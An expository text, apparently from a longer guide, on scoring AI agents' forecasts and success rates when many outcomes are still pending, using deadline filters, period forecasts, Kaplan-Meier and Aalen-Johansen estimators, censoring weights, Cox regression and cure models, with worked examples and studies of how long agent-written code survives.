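The rule has to go by a question's deadline, not its outcome. At a data cut in August 2024, the TikTok question is left out even though its answer is known. At a cut in January 2025, it is included along with every other question due by then, whether the answer was yes or no. For the thousand suppliers, this means leaving out every bankruptcy until the ten years are up. Early results are known only because of how they turned out, so they have to be left out even though that feels wasteful.

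Scoring forecasts only after their deadlines can exclude much of the data. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 predictions that staff at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had made about their grants. In March 2022, 1,448 of them (51%) were not yet due, and staff had scored only 743 as true or false, even though only 13% of the predictions were for four or more years ahead. With longer forecasts, the score can arrive too late to be useful. The US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake probabilities for California in 2008, and under this rule nobody can check them before 2038.

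The claims that pass the filter also have shorter horizons than those that don't. A company that scores its agent's forecasts after a year judges it on forecasts of a year or less, and skill at those may not carry over to ten-year forecasts. Paleka and colleagues point out that the usable period for backtests before the next model arrives keeps getting shorter, because a fair question has to resolve after the model's training data ends and developers now release models sooner after that date.

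Applying this filter also requires knowing the real deadline, which is the one in the question's wording. Metaculus lists a resolution date for each question but warns that the date is often only an approximation, used for purposes such as sorting. A question such as "When will the first humans land on Mars?" has no deadline, so an early answer would never be enough to get it through this filter.

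Even after the deadline, a no can be harder to record than a yes, because a single news report can establish that something happened, but a no requires evidence that it didn't. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a question that agents based on Gemini 3 Pro resolved incorrectly, about whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list between mid-October and the end of December 2025. The absence of news reports was weak evidence on such an obscure matter, though it would have settled a question about something like a US attack on Greenland.

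Filtering by deadline won't remove the bias if people record yeses promptly and leave the noes open. Open Philanthropy had 487 predictions that were overdue and unscored, and Prieto warns against treating them as a random sample. Metaculus has had a similar backlog. Someone who wrote many of its AI questions planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks, but had not done so eighteen months later. The filter works only if someone checks every claim on its due date, even when there has been no news about it.

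### Asking for a probability for each period

The other solution is for the agent to state how likely the supplier is to go bankrupt in the first year, in the second year and so on, instead of giving a single 10% for ten years. After one year, the company can score the first-year probability for all thousand suppliers, because it knows which of them went bankrupt that year. Lehmann considers this the better solution because it allows evaluation at any data cut without discarding anything.

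| Treatment after one year | Suppliers scored | Average Brier score of a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved cases only | about 10 | 0.81 |
| Open cases counted as noes | 1,000 | 0.018 |
| Wait for the deadline | none | none yet; about 0.09 after ten years |
| Score the first-year probability | 1,000 | 0.010 |

Paleka and colleagues explain that Brier scores for events with different base rates are not comparable, because rare events give low scores even to someone who knows only the base rate. The 0.010 in the last row therefore doesn't mean that the agent forecasts better over one year than over ten. The first-year score is useful for comparing two agents on the same suppliers and the same year.

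Forecasting platforms already collect forecasts in a suitable form. On Metaculus, a question can ask for a date, and forecasters spread their probability over a range of possible dates. One question asked when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly. Its range ended on 29 March 2022, and it resolved as "later" because no booster had flown by then. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site scores such a forecast like a yes-or-no question, using the probability the forecaster placed beyond the end of the range. Anyone can score a pending forecast the same way by treating the data cut as the end of the range.

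An older count of Metaculus questions on AI, for example, included 41 that asked when some development would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters expected. Five of those six resolved before the date by which forecasters had given the event a 25% chance of happening. The resolved questions alone suggest that AI was advancing faster than forecasters had predicted, but the forecasts also implied how likely each of the 41 events was to have happened by the time of the count.

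| Forecast chance of having resolved by then | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |

The forecasts implied that between about six and eight or nine of the eleven questions in the last three rows would resolve, but only four did. If anything, forecasters expected these developments too soon. This evidence is weak because the numbers are small and one unresolved question in the bottom row should perhaps have counted as resolved. Still, the apparent evidence for surprisingly fast progress came from looking only at questions that already had an answer.

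Period forecasts have drawbacks too. The agent has to produce ten numbers instead of one, and there may be very few events to check the early ones against. Among the thousand suppliers, the company should expect about ten bankruptcies in the first year, give or take three. That will usually be enough to show that a forecast of 2% a year was too high, but not a forecast of 1.2%. With a hundred suppliers there would be about one bankruptcy, and the company would learn almost nothing about the agent's accuracy from the first year.

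The score also covers only the years that have passed. An agent that is right about the first year of a ten-year forecast may still be wrong about the eighth. Splitting a forecast into more periods doesn't create more independent evidence. If a company asks whether a supplier will go bankrupt "by the end of 2027", "by the end of 2028" and so on, a bankruptcy in 2027 resolves all of those questions as yes at once.

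When an agent has given only a single probability for the whole period, the analyst can try to spread it over time afterwards. Lehmann suggests doing this for the California earthquake forecast, assuming a constant yearly risk. The Ridgecrest earthquakes of 2019 reached magnitude 7.1 in an area where the forecast gave less than a 10% chance of a quake above magnitude 6.7 in 30 years. At a constant yearly risk, the chance for the first eleven years was less than about 4%. One such earthquake doesn't refute the forecast, because California has many areas and earthquakes should hit a few of the unlikely ones. A fairer check would add up the probabilities for the elapsed years over all the areas, including those where nothing happened, and compare the total with the number of areas that had such an earthquake.

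A constant risk is a reasonable assumption for earthquakes but not for many of the things people ask agents about. If an agent gives a 40% chance that a law will pass by 2030, most of that probability may fall in the months after an election in 2028. If the company spreads the 40% evenly over the whole period, the agent will look too confident each year the law doesn't pass before the election. The company would then be scoring its own assumption about timing along with the agent's forecast. It can avoid this only by asking for the timing at the start.

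## Estimating success rates with pending tasks included

Estimates of success rates can use open tasks, because a task that has been open for four months didn't succeed in that time. Similarly, a company can score a yearly forecast after one year because it knows what happened in that year.

### Counting only tasks that are old enough

The simplest estimate that uses this is the *fixed-window score*, the share of tasks started at least d days ago that succeeded within d days of starting. In the earlier example, an agent starts ten tasks a week, of which six succeed after one week and four fail after five weeks. After four weeks, its resolved-only score is 100%. With a seven-day window, all 40 tasks are old enough to count and 24 succeeded in time, so the fixed-window score is 60%, the agent's true success rate.

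The score depends only on whether a task succeeded within the window, so it requires no guesses about pending tasks. But a short window measures speed as well as quality. If the window is seven days, for example, a success on day eight does not count. A long window excludes recent tasks, because their windows have not closed yet.

The table below lists ten tasks, few enough to work through by hand. The last column gives the months until each task resolved or, if it is still pending, until the data cutoff.

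| Task | Started, months before the data cut | Status | Months followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | success | 1 |
| B | 3 | success | 1 |
| C | 7 | success | 2 |
| D | 2 | pending | 2 |
| E | 5 | failure | 3 |
| F | 4 | pending | 4 |
| G | 9 | success | 5 |
| H | 12 | failure | 6 |
| I | 8 | pending | 8 |
| J | 11 | failure | 9 |

Four of the seven resolved tasks succeeded, so the resolved-only score is 57%. Only tasks A, C, G, H, I and J are old enough to score over a six-month window. Three of them succeeded within six months, so the six-month score is 50%. Task I is still pending after eight months, so it counts as not having succeeded within six.

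The score leaves out tasks B and E even though both have resolved, because counting recent tasks only if they resolved quickly would bring back the early-resolution bias.

With a two-month window, all ten tasks are old enough to count and the score is 30%. With a six-month window, the company excludes four of the ten because they are too recent.

### The Kaplan-Meier curve

The Kaplan-Meier curve uses every task for as long as someone has followed it. It estimates S(t), the share of tasks that are still unresolved t months after their start:

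S(t) = the product of (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ) over all resolution times tⱼ up to t.

Here dⱼ is the number of tasks that resolved at time tⱼ, and nⱼ is the number *at risk*, meaning open and still being followed just before tⱼ. A pending task counts as at risk until it reaches its current age, and not after. If a resolution and the end of another task's follow-up fall in the same month, the convention is to count the resolution first.

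At month 1, ten tasks are at risk and two resolve, so 80% remain open. At month 2, one of the remaining eight resolves, which leaves 80% × 7/8 = 70% open. Task D then drops out of the count because nobody has observed it beyond month 2, so six tasks are at risk at month 3. Task E fails that month, which leaves 70% × 5/6 = 58.3% open.

D therefore provides two months of evidence about how long tasks stay open. The only assumption about D's next month is that it will go like the next month of the six tasks still being followed.

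### Separating successes from failures

The Kaplan-Meier curve shows how many tasks have resolved but not how they ended. Aalen and Johansen published a more general estimator in 1978 that divides the resolved share by outcome. For success, it is

F(t) = the sum of S(tⱼ₋₁) × sⱼ/nⱼ over all resolution times tⱼ up to t,

where sⱼ is the number of successes at tⱼ and S(tⱼ₋₁) is the share of tasks that were open just before. The result is the *cumulative incidence* of success, the estimated share of all started tasks that have succeeded by age t. Using failures in place of successes gives the cumulative incidence of failure.

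| Month | At risk | Successes | Failures | Still open | Succeeded by then | Failed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 58.3% | 30.0% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 43.8% | 44.6% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 29.2% | 44.6% | 26.3% |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 44.6% | 55.4% |

For example, 58.3% of tasks were open just before month 5, and one of the four at risk succeeded at month 5. This adds 58.3% × 1/4 = 14.6 points to the 30% that had already succeeded. By month 6, an estimated 44.6% of tasks have succeeded, 26.3% have failed and 29.2% are unresolved, which adds up to 100% apart from rounding.

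For the agent that starts ten tasks a week, the estimator gives 60% success and 40% unresolved after four weeks, and 60% success and 40% failure after ten weeks. Both estimates are exactly right, whereas the resolved-only score is still 71% at week ten.

### Why a failure is not a censored task

Survival software often accepts only one kind of event, so someone estimating a success rate may enter successes as events and everything else, including failures, as censored. For the ten tasks, one minus the resulting Kaplan-Meier curve gives a success rate of 47.5% at month 6 instead of 44.6%.

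This is wrong because the estimator treats a censored task as one that can still succeed. When a pending task drops out, the estimator passes its share to the tasks still being followed and uses their outcomes to estimate the unknown one. But E failed at month 3, so it cannot succeed at month 5. Entering it as censored still passes its 11.7 points to other tasks, and the quarter that ends up with task G accounts for the 2.9-point difference.

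The error grows as more tasks fail. If the failure rate is also calculated this way, with successes treated as censored, it reaches 100% at month 9, and the two rates then add up to 147.5%. Each rate is an estimate of what would happen if the other outcome were impossible. That isn't the agent's success rate, though a company might occasionally want to know it.

### Weighting the resolved tasks

Giving more weight to some of the tasks with known outcomes produces the same 44.6%. When D drops out at month 2, six other tasks are still open. D's weight of 1 is split equally among them, so each now counts as 7/6 of a task. When F drops out at month 4, its weight of 7/6 is split equally among the four remaining tasks. Each then has a weight of 7/6 + 7/24 = 35/24, or about 1.46.

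Task G succeeded at month 5, so it counts as 35/24 of a success. A, B and C resolved before any task dropped out and keep a weight of 1. The estimated success rate at month 6 is therefore

(1 + 1 + 1 + 35/24) / 10 = 44.6%.

The failures of E, with weight 7/6, and H, with weight 35/24, add up to 26.3% in the same way.

These are called *inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* because each one equals 1/G, where G is the estimated probability that a task would still be under observation at that age. G is a Kaplan-Meier estimate with the roles reversed, so dropping out is the event. One of seven tasks drops out at month 2 and one of five at month 4, so G is 6/7 × 4/5 = 24/35 at month 5.

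The weights are more flexible than the curve because they work with any score calculated task by task. The company can also estimate G separately for different kinds of task. If it stops following small jobs sooner than large ones, for example, the small jobs it did follow get larger weights.

### A Brier score for forecasts about open tasks

Suppose the agent also stated, for each task, the probability that it would succeed within six months. In 1999, Graf, Schmoor and colleagues, in *Assessment and comparison of prognostic classification schemes for survival data*, used censoring weights to calculate a Brier score when some outcomes are missing. A version for success by age t is

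Brier score at t = (1/N) × the sum of wᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the stated probability and yᵢ is 1 if task i had succeeded by t and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ depends on what is known:

- If the task resolved by t, the weight is 1/G at the time it resolved.
- If someone has followed the task past t and it was still open then, the weight is 1/G at t.
- If the task is pending and younger than t, the weight is 0.

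In the example, tasks D and F get no weight. Tasks A, B, C and G count as yes, and tasks E, H, I and J count as no. Task I is pending and task J failed only at month 9, but we know that neither had succeeded by month 6.

Suppose one agent predicted a 60% chance of success for every task and another predicted 45%. On the seven resolved tasks alone, the first agent looks better, with a Brier score of 0.246 against 0.260. With the weights, the second is better, with 0.247 against 0.271. The resolved tasks contain too many successes, which favors the more optimistic agent.

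### When pending tasks are different

The Kaplan-Meier curve, the Aalen-Johansen estimator and the basic weights all assume *independent censoring*, meaning that tasks cut off at a given age would have turned out like the comparable tasks still being followed at that age. For the ten tasks, the true six-month success rate must be between 40% and 60%, depending on whether D and F succeed by then. The estimate of 44.6% counts those two together as slightly less than half a success.

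A data cut on a fixed date gives the newest tasks the least time to resolve, even though the date has nothing to do with how any task is going. Suppose an agent received 100 easy tasks a year ago and 100 hard ones three months ago. Of the easy tasks, 30 succeeded in the first three months and 30 more in the next three. Of the hard tasks, ten have succeeded so far and ten more will in the next three months. No task of either kind fails in its first six months.

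The estimator correctly gives a three-month success rate of 20% for all tasks. But its data for months four to six come only from the easy tasks, where 30 of the 70 still open succeeded. It therefore gives a six-month success rate of 20% + 80% × 30/70 = 54%, when the true rate is 40%. The fixed-window score is 60%, which is correct for the easy tasks but does not cover the hard ones.

Separate curves for easy and hard tasks would show the problem, since their three-month success rates are 30% and 10%. They wouldn't solve it, because the curve for hard tasks stops at month three. For now, the company can honestly report only the three-month rate for hard tasks.

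A new agent version causes the same problem. If version 5 replaced version 4 three months ago, the first three months of the curve mix both versions and the rest describes only version 4. The six-month success rate then describes neither version accurately. When an upgrade makes a large difference, the company has to start a new curve, even though it will be short.

Clients who stop reporting on bad work are harder to correct for. Suppose 100 clients each receive one piece of work, half of it good. All 50 clients with good work report a success after two months. Of the 50 with bad work, 20 report a failure after two months and 30 stop answering after one month. If the company treats those 30 as censored, 70 tasks are at risk at month two and 50 of them succeed, for an estimated success rate of 71%. The resolved-only score is also 71%, so the more sophisticated method is no more accurate here.

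Calculating weights separately for different kinds of client helps only if, within each kind, silence is unrelated to the quality of the work. Here every silent client's task failed, but the record doesn't show this because those outcomes are missing. The company could detect the problem by phoning a random sample of the silent clients. Even ten answers would be enough, since all ten would be failures.

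The company can more easily detect whether recent tasks are harder. It can group tasks by the month they started and compare the share of each group that succeeded within the first few weeks. It shouldn't combine the groups in one curve if these early rates differ. Matching early rates are encouraging, but they don't prove that the groups' later success rates will match too.

Censoring also makes sense only for open tasks that can still resolve.

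### The end of the curve

Even when independent censoring holds, the right-hand end of a curve depends on very few tasks. In the example, only J is at risk at month 9, and its weight is 35/12, so it counts as almost three tasks. Because J failed, the estimated shares at month 9 are 44.6% success and 55.4% failure. If it had succeeded, they would have been 73.8% and 26.3%.

Greenwood's formula gives an approximate standard error for the share still open:

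S(t) × the square root of the sum of dⱼ/(nⱼ(nⱼ − dⱼ)) over all resolution times up to t.

The standard error at month 6 is 17 percentage points, so a rough 95% interval for the 29.2% estimate runs from zero to about 62%. More than three quarters of the sum under the square root comes from months 5 and 6, when only four and three tasks were at risk. Giving the agent many new tasks this month would barely improve the six-month estimate until those tasks were several months old.

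Even in a large dataset, the end of a survival curve can depend on very few units. In *Will It Survive?*, the study of merged code by Rahman and colleagues, the curve for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code drops at day 223, and the one for Devin drops at day 313. Each drop was caused by a single pull request. Most of the first group's pull requests were merged in June and July 2025, and observation ended on 31 December, so few of them could be followed that long. Printing the number at risk under the curve helps readers see where it becomes unreliable. When units are grouped, as lines are in a pull request, the number of independent groups is more informative than the number of units.

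### Comparing agents that do different work

Two agents' curves can differ because one of them got easier tasks. Suppose half of all maintenance tasks succeed in the first month but only a tenth of new features do, whichever agent does the work. An agent with 80 maintenance tasks and 20 features will have 42 successes after a month, while one with the opposite mix will have 18.

*Hazard regression* compares tasks of the same age and, if the analyst asks for it, the same kind. The *hazard* is the rate at which open tasks resolve at a given age. In the model that Cox introduced in 1972, it is

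h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx),

where h₀(t) is a baseline that can have any shape and x describes the task, for example 1 for one agent and 0 for the other. The hazard ratio between the agents is exp(β). The regression estimates it by looking at each moment when a task resolved and asking which of the tasks open at that age it was. A pending task takes part in every such comparison up to its current age.

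The analyst can account for different task mixes through *stratification*, which gives each kind of task its own baseline. The regression then compares the agents separately on maintenance and on features, and the hazard ratio in the example is 1. Stratification works only where both agents have done the same kind of work, and it can't adjust for unrecorded differences in difficulty.

A simpler version divides time into steps. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 trials of a game in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait until the end for a larger one. They modelled the chance of giving in at step t, for an agent that had held out until then, as

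logit h(t) = αₜ + βx,

with a separate αₜ for each step and x for the model, the instructions and whether the agent could see what others did. This is an ordinary logistic regression with one row per trial and step. A track record would have one row per task and month, and a task would simply stop supplying rows when it resolved or reached the data cut. The ten example tasks would supply 41 rows, with a success in four of them and a failure in three.

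Bogdanov and colleagues call the trials that reached step 20 censored, but in a track record these would be resolved successes, because the agents had waited and received the larger reward.

When tasks can end in success or failure, a regression on the success hazard alone (the rate at which pending tasks succeed) doesn't show which agent succeeds more often. If hazards are constant over time, the share of tasks that eventually succeed is the success hazard divided by the sum of the success and failure hazards. An agent with double another's success and failure hazards therefore finishes tasks faster but eventually succeeds at the same share of them. To compare success rates, the company needs to estimate both hazards and combine them, or use a method such as the Fine-Gray model, which directly models cumulative incidence, the share of tasks that have succeeded by a given time.

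### How long agents' code lasts

Researchers have applied these methods to merged agent code, and some of their results appear to conflict. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) collected about 110,000 pull requests from June to August 2025 by humans and by Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Jules and Devin for *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, and concluded that agents' code changes more over time than human code. Rahman and colleagues found in *Will It Survive?* that agents' code is not modified sooner than human code in the same projects.

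*Will It Survive?* uses a Cox regression with a separate baseline for each of 215 projects and adjusts for pull request size. When every pull request has equal weight, the hazard ratio for modification of agents' lines relative to human lines is 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93). For Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code together it is 0.76, so at any given moment a still-unmodified line from these agents was 24% less likely to be modified than a still-unmodified human line. For Devin it is 0.95, which is compatible with no difference.

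A single hazard ratio assumes that the ratio is the same at every age, and a statistical test clearly rejected this. Splitting the follow-up into periods shows why (95% intervals in brackets):

| Time since the merge | All agents | All except Devin |
|---|---|---|
| First 14 days | 1.01 (0.83 to 1.23) | 1.10 (0.84 to 1.44) |
| Days 14 to 90 | 0.85 (0.72 to 1.01) | 0.79 (0.64 to 0.99) |
| After day 90 | 0.65 (0.53 to 0.80) | 0.47 (0.36 to 0.61) |

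*Will It Survive?* finds an advantage for agents only after the first two weeks. Popescu and colleagues checked the code after three days, one week and three weeks, so they mostly covered the period in which that paper finds no advantage either. Over the first 90 days, it finds that agents' lines stayed unmodified for only 0.8 days longer on average, with an interval from 2.3 days shorter to 3.8 days longer.

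The studies also count different things. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman and colleagues report that Popescu and colleagues looked at the first commit in each pull request and found that human commits more often kept all of their added lines, though the differences were small. This measure disadvantages large commits. If each line has a 99% chance of surviving, independently of the others, a ten-line commit has a 90% chance of keeping every line, and a hundred-line commit has a 37% chance. If agents' commits are larger, they will do worse on this measure even if their lines last just as long.

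The projects also differ. Popescu and colleagues stress that most agents' pull requests are in projects with very few stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, whereas all the projects in *Will It Survive?* had at least 500 stars.

Together, the two studies suggest that code written by agents is modified about as often as human code in the first weeks, or slightly more often. The later advantage of Copilot and Codex is less certain, because their pull requests were merged later in the year than the human ones (a median of 18 June against 9 April), so their third month after merging fell in a different period of each project's history. Comparing only code merged in the same project and the same month gives a hazard ratio of 0.96, with a wide interval from 0.74 to 1.24. Only 128 of the 657 combinations of project and month contained both agent and human code.

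Devin's result also depends on the period studied. Its hazard ratio is 0.61 instead of 0.95 among pull requests merged from 16 May 2025 onwards. Devin may have improved, or its users may have given it different work, but a single curve for the whole year does not show the change.

A third study, by Xia and Miller, found a different pattern again. As Rahman and colleagues describe it, the study followed code in 182 projects for up to a year and treated changes made for different reasons as competing outcomes, just as success and failure compete in a track record. Agents' lines were modified or removed about as fast as human lines overall (hazard ratio 1.11, not significant), but they were changed by bug fixes sooner than human lines were (1.49). *Will It Survive?* found that bug fixes made up only a slightly larger share of the commits that changed agents' code (35.6%) than of those that changed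 human code (32.5%). When Rahman and colleagues reran Xia and Miller's design on their own data, the bug-fix result depended on which method they used to classify the commits.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* runs 88 versions of the analysis to see how much such choices matter. In 15 of the 22 versions that compare Devin's code with human code across projects, Devin's code is modified significantly sooner if each line counts as independent evidence. Only three of the 22 remain significant once the analysis allows for lines in the same project changing together, which is no more than random labels produce. A single commit that reformats a file can change thousands of lines, so those changes aren't independent. A company whose agent did 200 tasks for five clients has the same problem, because one client's change of policy may decide forty outcomes.

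### Survival-based rewards for choosing agents

Some systems decide which of several agents should get each new task and learn from the results. Antony Oliver, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty*, suggest a reward for such systems based on survival analysis:

R = δ × S(T)^θ.

T is the time the agent took, S(T) is the probability that this agent would have taken longer on a task of this type, and θ adjusts for the difficulty of the particular task. δ is 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it is censored. An agent scores 0.8 if it finishes a task of average difficulty (θ = 1) in less time than it would take on 80% of tasks of that type. A pending task scores 0, regardless of when it started.

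The formula is unsuitable for comparing agents without changes, because S is the agent's own curve and the reward therefore measures each agent against itself. Once every task is complete, the values of S(T)^θ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average reward is 0.5 for both fast and slow agents.

Agents' average rewards can then differ only because some tasks are pending. When θ = 1, an agent's average reward is (1 − (1 − q)²)/2, where q is the share of its tasks that would be complete by the age at which observation stops. An agent whose tasks are old enough for 80% to be complete averages 0.48, while an equally good agent with newer tasks, only 20% of them complete, averages 0.18. The paper assumes independent censoring, but this doesn't remove the bias, because the formula gives completed tasks no extra weight to make up for the pending ones. Measuring all agents against one common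 curve and adding censoring weights would fix both problems, but the reward would still depend on when a task was completed and not on whether the work was good.

These objections don't affect the paper's main results. Antony Oliver and colleagues present the formula as one possible choice, and their mathematical guarantee requires only that rewards are bounded. Their main experiments use simulated rewards and a diagnosis task with 569 breast tumour cases, in which the chosen agent immediately received 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The paper also reports simulations with survival-based measures, but no test on real work with pending outcomes.

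### Common coding errors

Companies may ask an agent to do these calculations, and agents sometimes get them wrong. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-MD-bench*, gave four AI research agents 15 medical prediction tasks, seven of which involved survival times with censored patients. Of the 79 valid submissions for those seven tasks, eight handled censoring incorrectly. Three came from Codex and five from Autoresearch, which is Codex with instructions to test one change at a time. (All the agents ran on the same language model, Qwen3.8 Flash, and another language model reviewed their code, so the error rate may not hold elsewhere.)

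Most of the errors were simple:

- Three submissions treated censored patients as if they had died. The software they used expects a negative number for a censored patient, and the agents left the numbers positive.
- One submission labelled patients who had dropped out before a given date as alive on that date. Another added 100,000 to the time of every censored patient, which kept them all under observation for ever.
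- One submission applied censoring weights to the patients who had died but not to those known to have survived, which made the predicted risk of death too high.

Applied to the ten tasks, these errors would change the estimates at month 6 as follows.

| Treatment of the ten tasks | Succeeded | Failed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 44.6% | 26.3% | 29.2% |
| Pending tasks entered as failures at their current age | 40.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
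| Pending tasks entered as still open at month 6 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Weights on resolved tasks only | 49.1% | 28.9% | 22.0% |

All eight submissions still beat a simple baseline model on the benchmark's main measure, which rewards ranking patients correctly by risk and can do so even when every probability is wrong. Each submission combined several models, and the error affected only some of them. The affected models contributed between about 1.5% and about 71% of the combined prediction, depending on the submission.

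Checking the predicted probabilities requires an estimate that allows for censoring. Zhou and colleagues sorted patients into ten groups by predicted survival and compared each group's average prediction with its Kaplan-Meier estimate. A company could do the same with its agent's forecasts of success, using the Aalen-Johansen estimator so that failures don't count as censored. The benchmark has this problem in two tasks on death from breast cancer. They treat deaths from other causes as censored, so their Kaplan-Meier estimates overstate how many patients will die of breast cancer.

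Running the code on a small record with a known answer, such as the ten tasks above, would catch the errors in the table, but not the error in the remaining two submissions. These used a US health survey that examined people between 2011 and 2016 and recorded deaths until the end of 2019. How long a participant could be followed depended entirely on when they were examined, but the agents calculated the weights as if it were the same for everyone. The most recent participants had been followed for less than six years, so the data could show that they had died within six years but not that they had survived that long. The models used the survey year as an input, and nearly all the known outcomes for the latest years were deaths, which is probably why the predicted chance of survival fell to between 10% and 30% for some survey years.

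## Tasks that will never get an outcome

Survival methods help with late outcomes, but they can't supply an outcome for a task that will never have one, such as the freight advice that the logistics manager ignored. Even when somebody closes such a task, the company has to decide how to count it.

### Why outcomes never arrive

A missing outcome biases a success rate only if its cause is related to how well the agent did. One way to check is to ask whether the task would have received a verdict if the agent had done better work.

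A cancelled task may or may not reflect on the agent's work. A company that drops a product because of a budget cut would have dropped it whatever the agent wrote, but a manager might drop one after reading the agent's weak launch plan. Cancellation can even be a sign of good work, if the agent correctly warned that the product would lose money. Sometimes the agent's supplier is the cause. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* attributes 23 rejections to problems on the supplier's side, such as Copilot reaching its request limit. These rejections are not evidence about the quality of the agent's code, but a company deciding which service to buy should count them.

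Unclear criteria are usually the fault of whoever wrote the question. If the company asks whether a launch will "go well" and then can't agree on the answer, the agent isn't to blame. The agent is to blame for a vague claim it wrote itself, because such a claim can't be proved wrong. In *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026), eight language models wrote questions whose answers would help to forecast a larger event. Between 86.0% and 95.2% of each model's 293 questions were clear enough to resolve. The rest scored zero, the lowest possible score, so that no model could gain by being vague. Leaving them out would have raised the average score by 16% for Llama 3.3, which had the most unresolvable questions, and by 5% for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the fewest.

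Evidence is often lost for reasons outside the agent's control, such as when a government agency stops publishing a statistic. The agent's work can also cause the loss, such as when clients stop answering because the work was bad.

Superseded work is harder to classify. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), a study of 600 rejected pull requests, includes one that was closed because newer changes had made it obsolete. A faster agent might have avoided that. Another was closed because a later pull request combined all the related changes, so the project may well have used the agent's code even though the pull request counts as rejected.

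Finally, some tasks stay open because nobody goes back to close them. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* reports that the most common reason agents' pull requests weren't merged was that reviewers abandoned them. Reviewers may be avoiding pull requests that are unpleasant to review, so abandonment may not be only bad luck for the agent. One reviewer complained about the size of a pull request and asked for smaller ones.

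The share of rejections with no known cause depends on what researchers accept as evidence. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear feedback from reviewers in 67.9% of the rejections it sampled. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* found no visible reason in about half that share, but it also used test results as evidence and first excluded pull requests without any human comments.

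### The cure model

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with patients who will never relapse. In 1949 Boag published a method for estimating the share of cancer patients whom treatment had cured, and the *cure model* grew out of this work. Applied to a track record, it is

share still open at age t = c + (1 − c)S(t),

where c is the share of tasks that will never resolve and S(t) is the share of the other tasks that are still open at age t. As t grows, S(t) falls to zero and the curve flattens out at c. (The name is unfortunate here, since the "cured" tasks are the dead ones.)

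Suppose that 30% of an agent's tasks never resolve and the rest take three months on average, with exponential waiting times (a task that will resolve has the same chance of doing so in each month it is still open). The table compares this record with one in which every task eventually resolves, also with exponential waiting times, after 5.13 months on average.

| Age in months | Open if 30% never resolve | Open if all resolve |
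|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% | 82.3% |
| 2 | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| 6 | 39.5% | 31.1% |
| 12 | 31.3% | 9.7% |

During the first three months, the two curves are never much more than two percentage points apart. With 100 tasks, the standard error of each share is four or five points, so the company couldn't tell which curve its tasks were following. But of the 56 tasks still open at month 3, only 26 will ever resolve on the first curve, while all of them will on the second.

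More tasks would let us tell these two curves apart, but only because both assume exponential waiting times. If the 30% were all going to resolve in month 13, the record before then would look the same as if they were never going to resolve, even with a million tasks.

This uncertainty doesn't affect the fixed-window score or the Aalen-Johansen estimate. Both depend only on whether a task had succeeded by a given age, and a dead task has not succeeded at any age. The value of c matters for estimating how many tasks will eventually succeed, or how many of the open ones are worth waiting for.

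### How much follow-up is enough

Maller and Zhou worked out in the 1990s when the end of a Kaplan-Meier curve gives a reliable estimate of c. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, state the condition as

τ_F ≤ τ_G,

where τ_F is the longest time that a task which can resolve might take, and τ_G is the longest time for which the company could have followed a task. In other words, follow-up has to last until every task that can resolve has had time to do so. If it is shorter, the end of the curve still includes slow tasks and overstates c. In the example, a company that read c off the curve at month 3 would get 55.8% instead of 30%.

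Taken literally, the condition almost never holds, because there is usually some small chance of a very late result. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, therefore call follow-up practically sufficient if the chance that a case which can resolve will do so after the study ends is below a small threshold, such as 1%. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, show how to turn a threshold like this into a waiting time by fitting a cure model and solving for t. With exponential waiting times that average three months, the answer is

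t = 3 × ln(1/0.01) = 13.8 months.

At that age the curve is at 30.7%, close to the true 30%. The calculation assumes the fitted curve is right at ages nobody has observed yet. If some tasks are waiting for an annual review, the curve may flatten months before they resolve.

If tasks are still resolving near the end of the follow-up period, that period may be too short to show how many will never resolve. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues apply a formal test for this to data on 261 leukaemia patients. The last event (a relapse, death or failed treatment) came after 4.60 years, and the longest follow-up was 7.28 years, a gap of 2.68 years. The test counts the events in the 2.68 years leading up to the last one. There were 19, more than the critical value of 9.41, so follow-up was long enough. Had events continued until the end, the gap would have been short and the count low. The Kaplan-Meier curve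 levelled off at 32.7%, and a fitted cure model estimated that 32.2% of patients were cured. When the researchers cut the same data off at one year, the curve was still falling, so there was no plateau from which to estimate the cured share.

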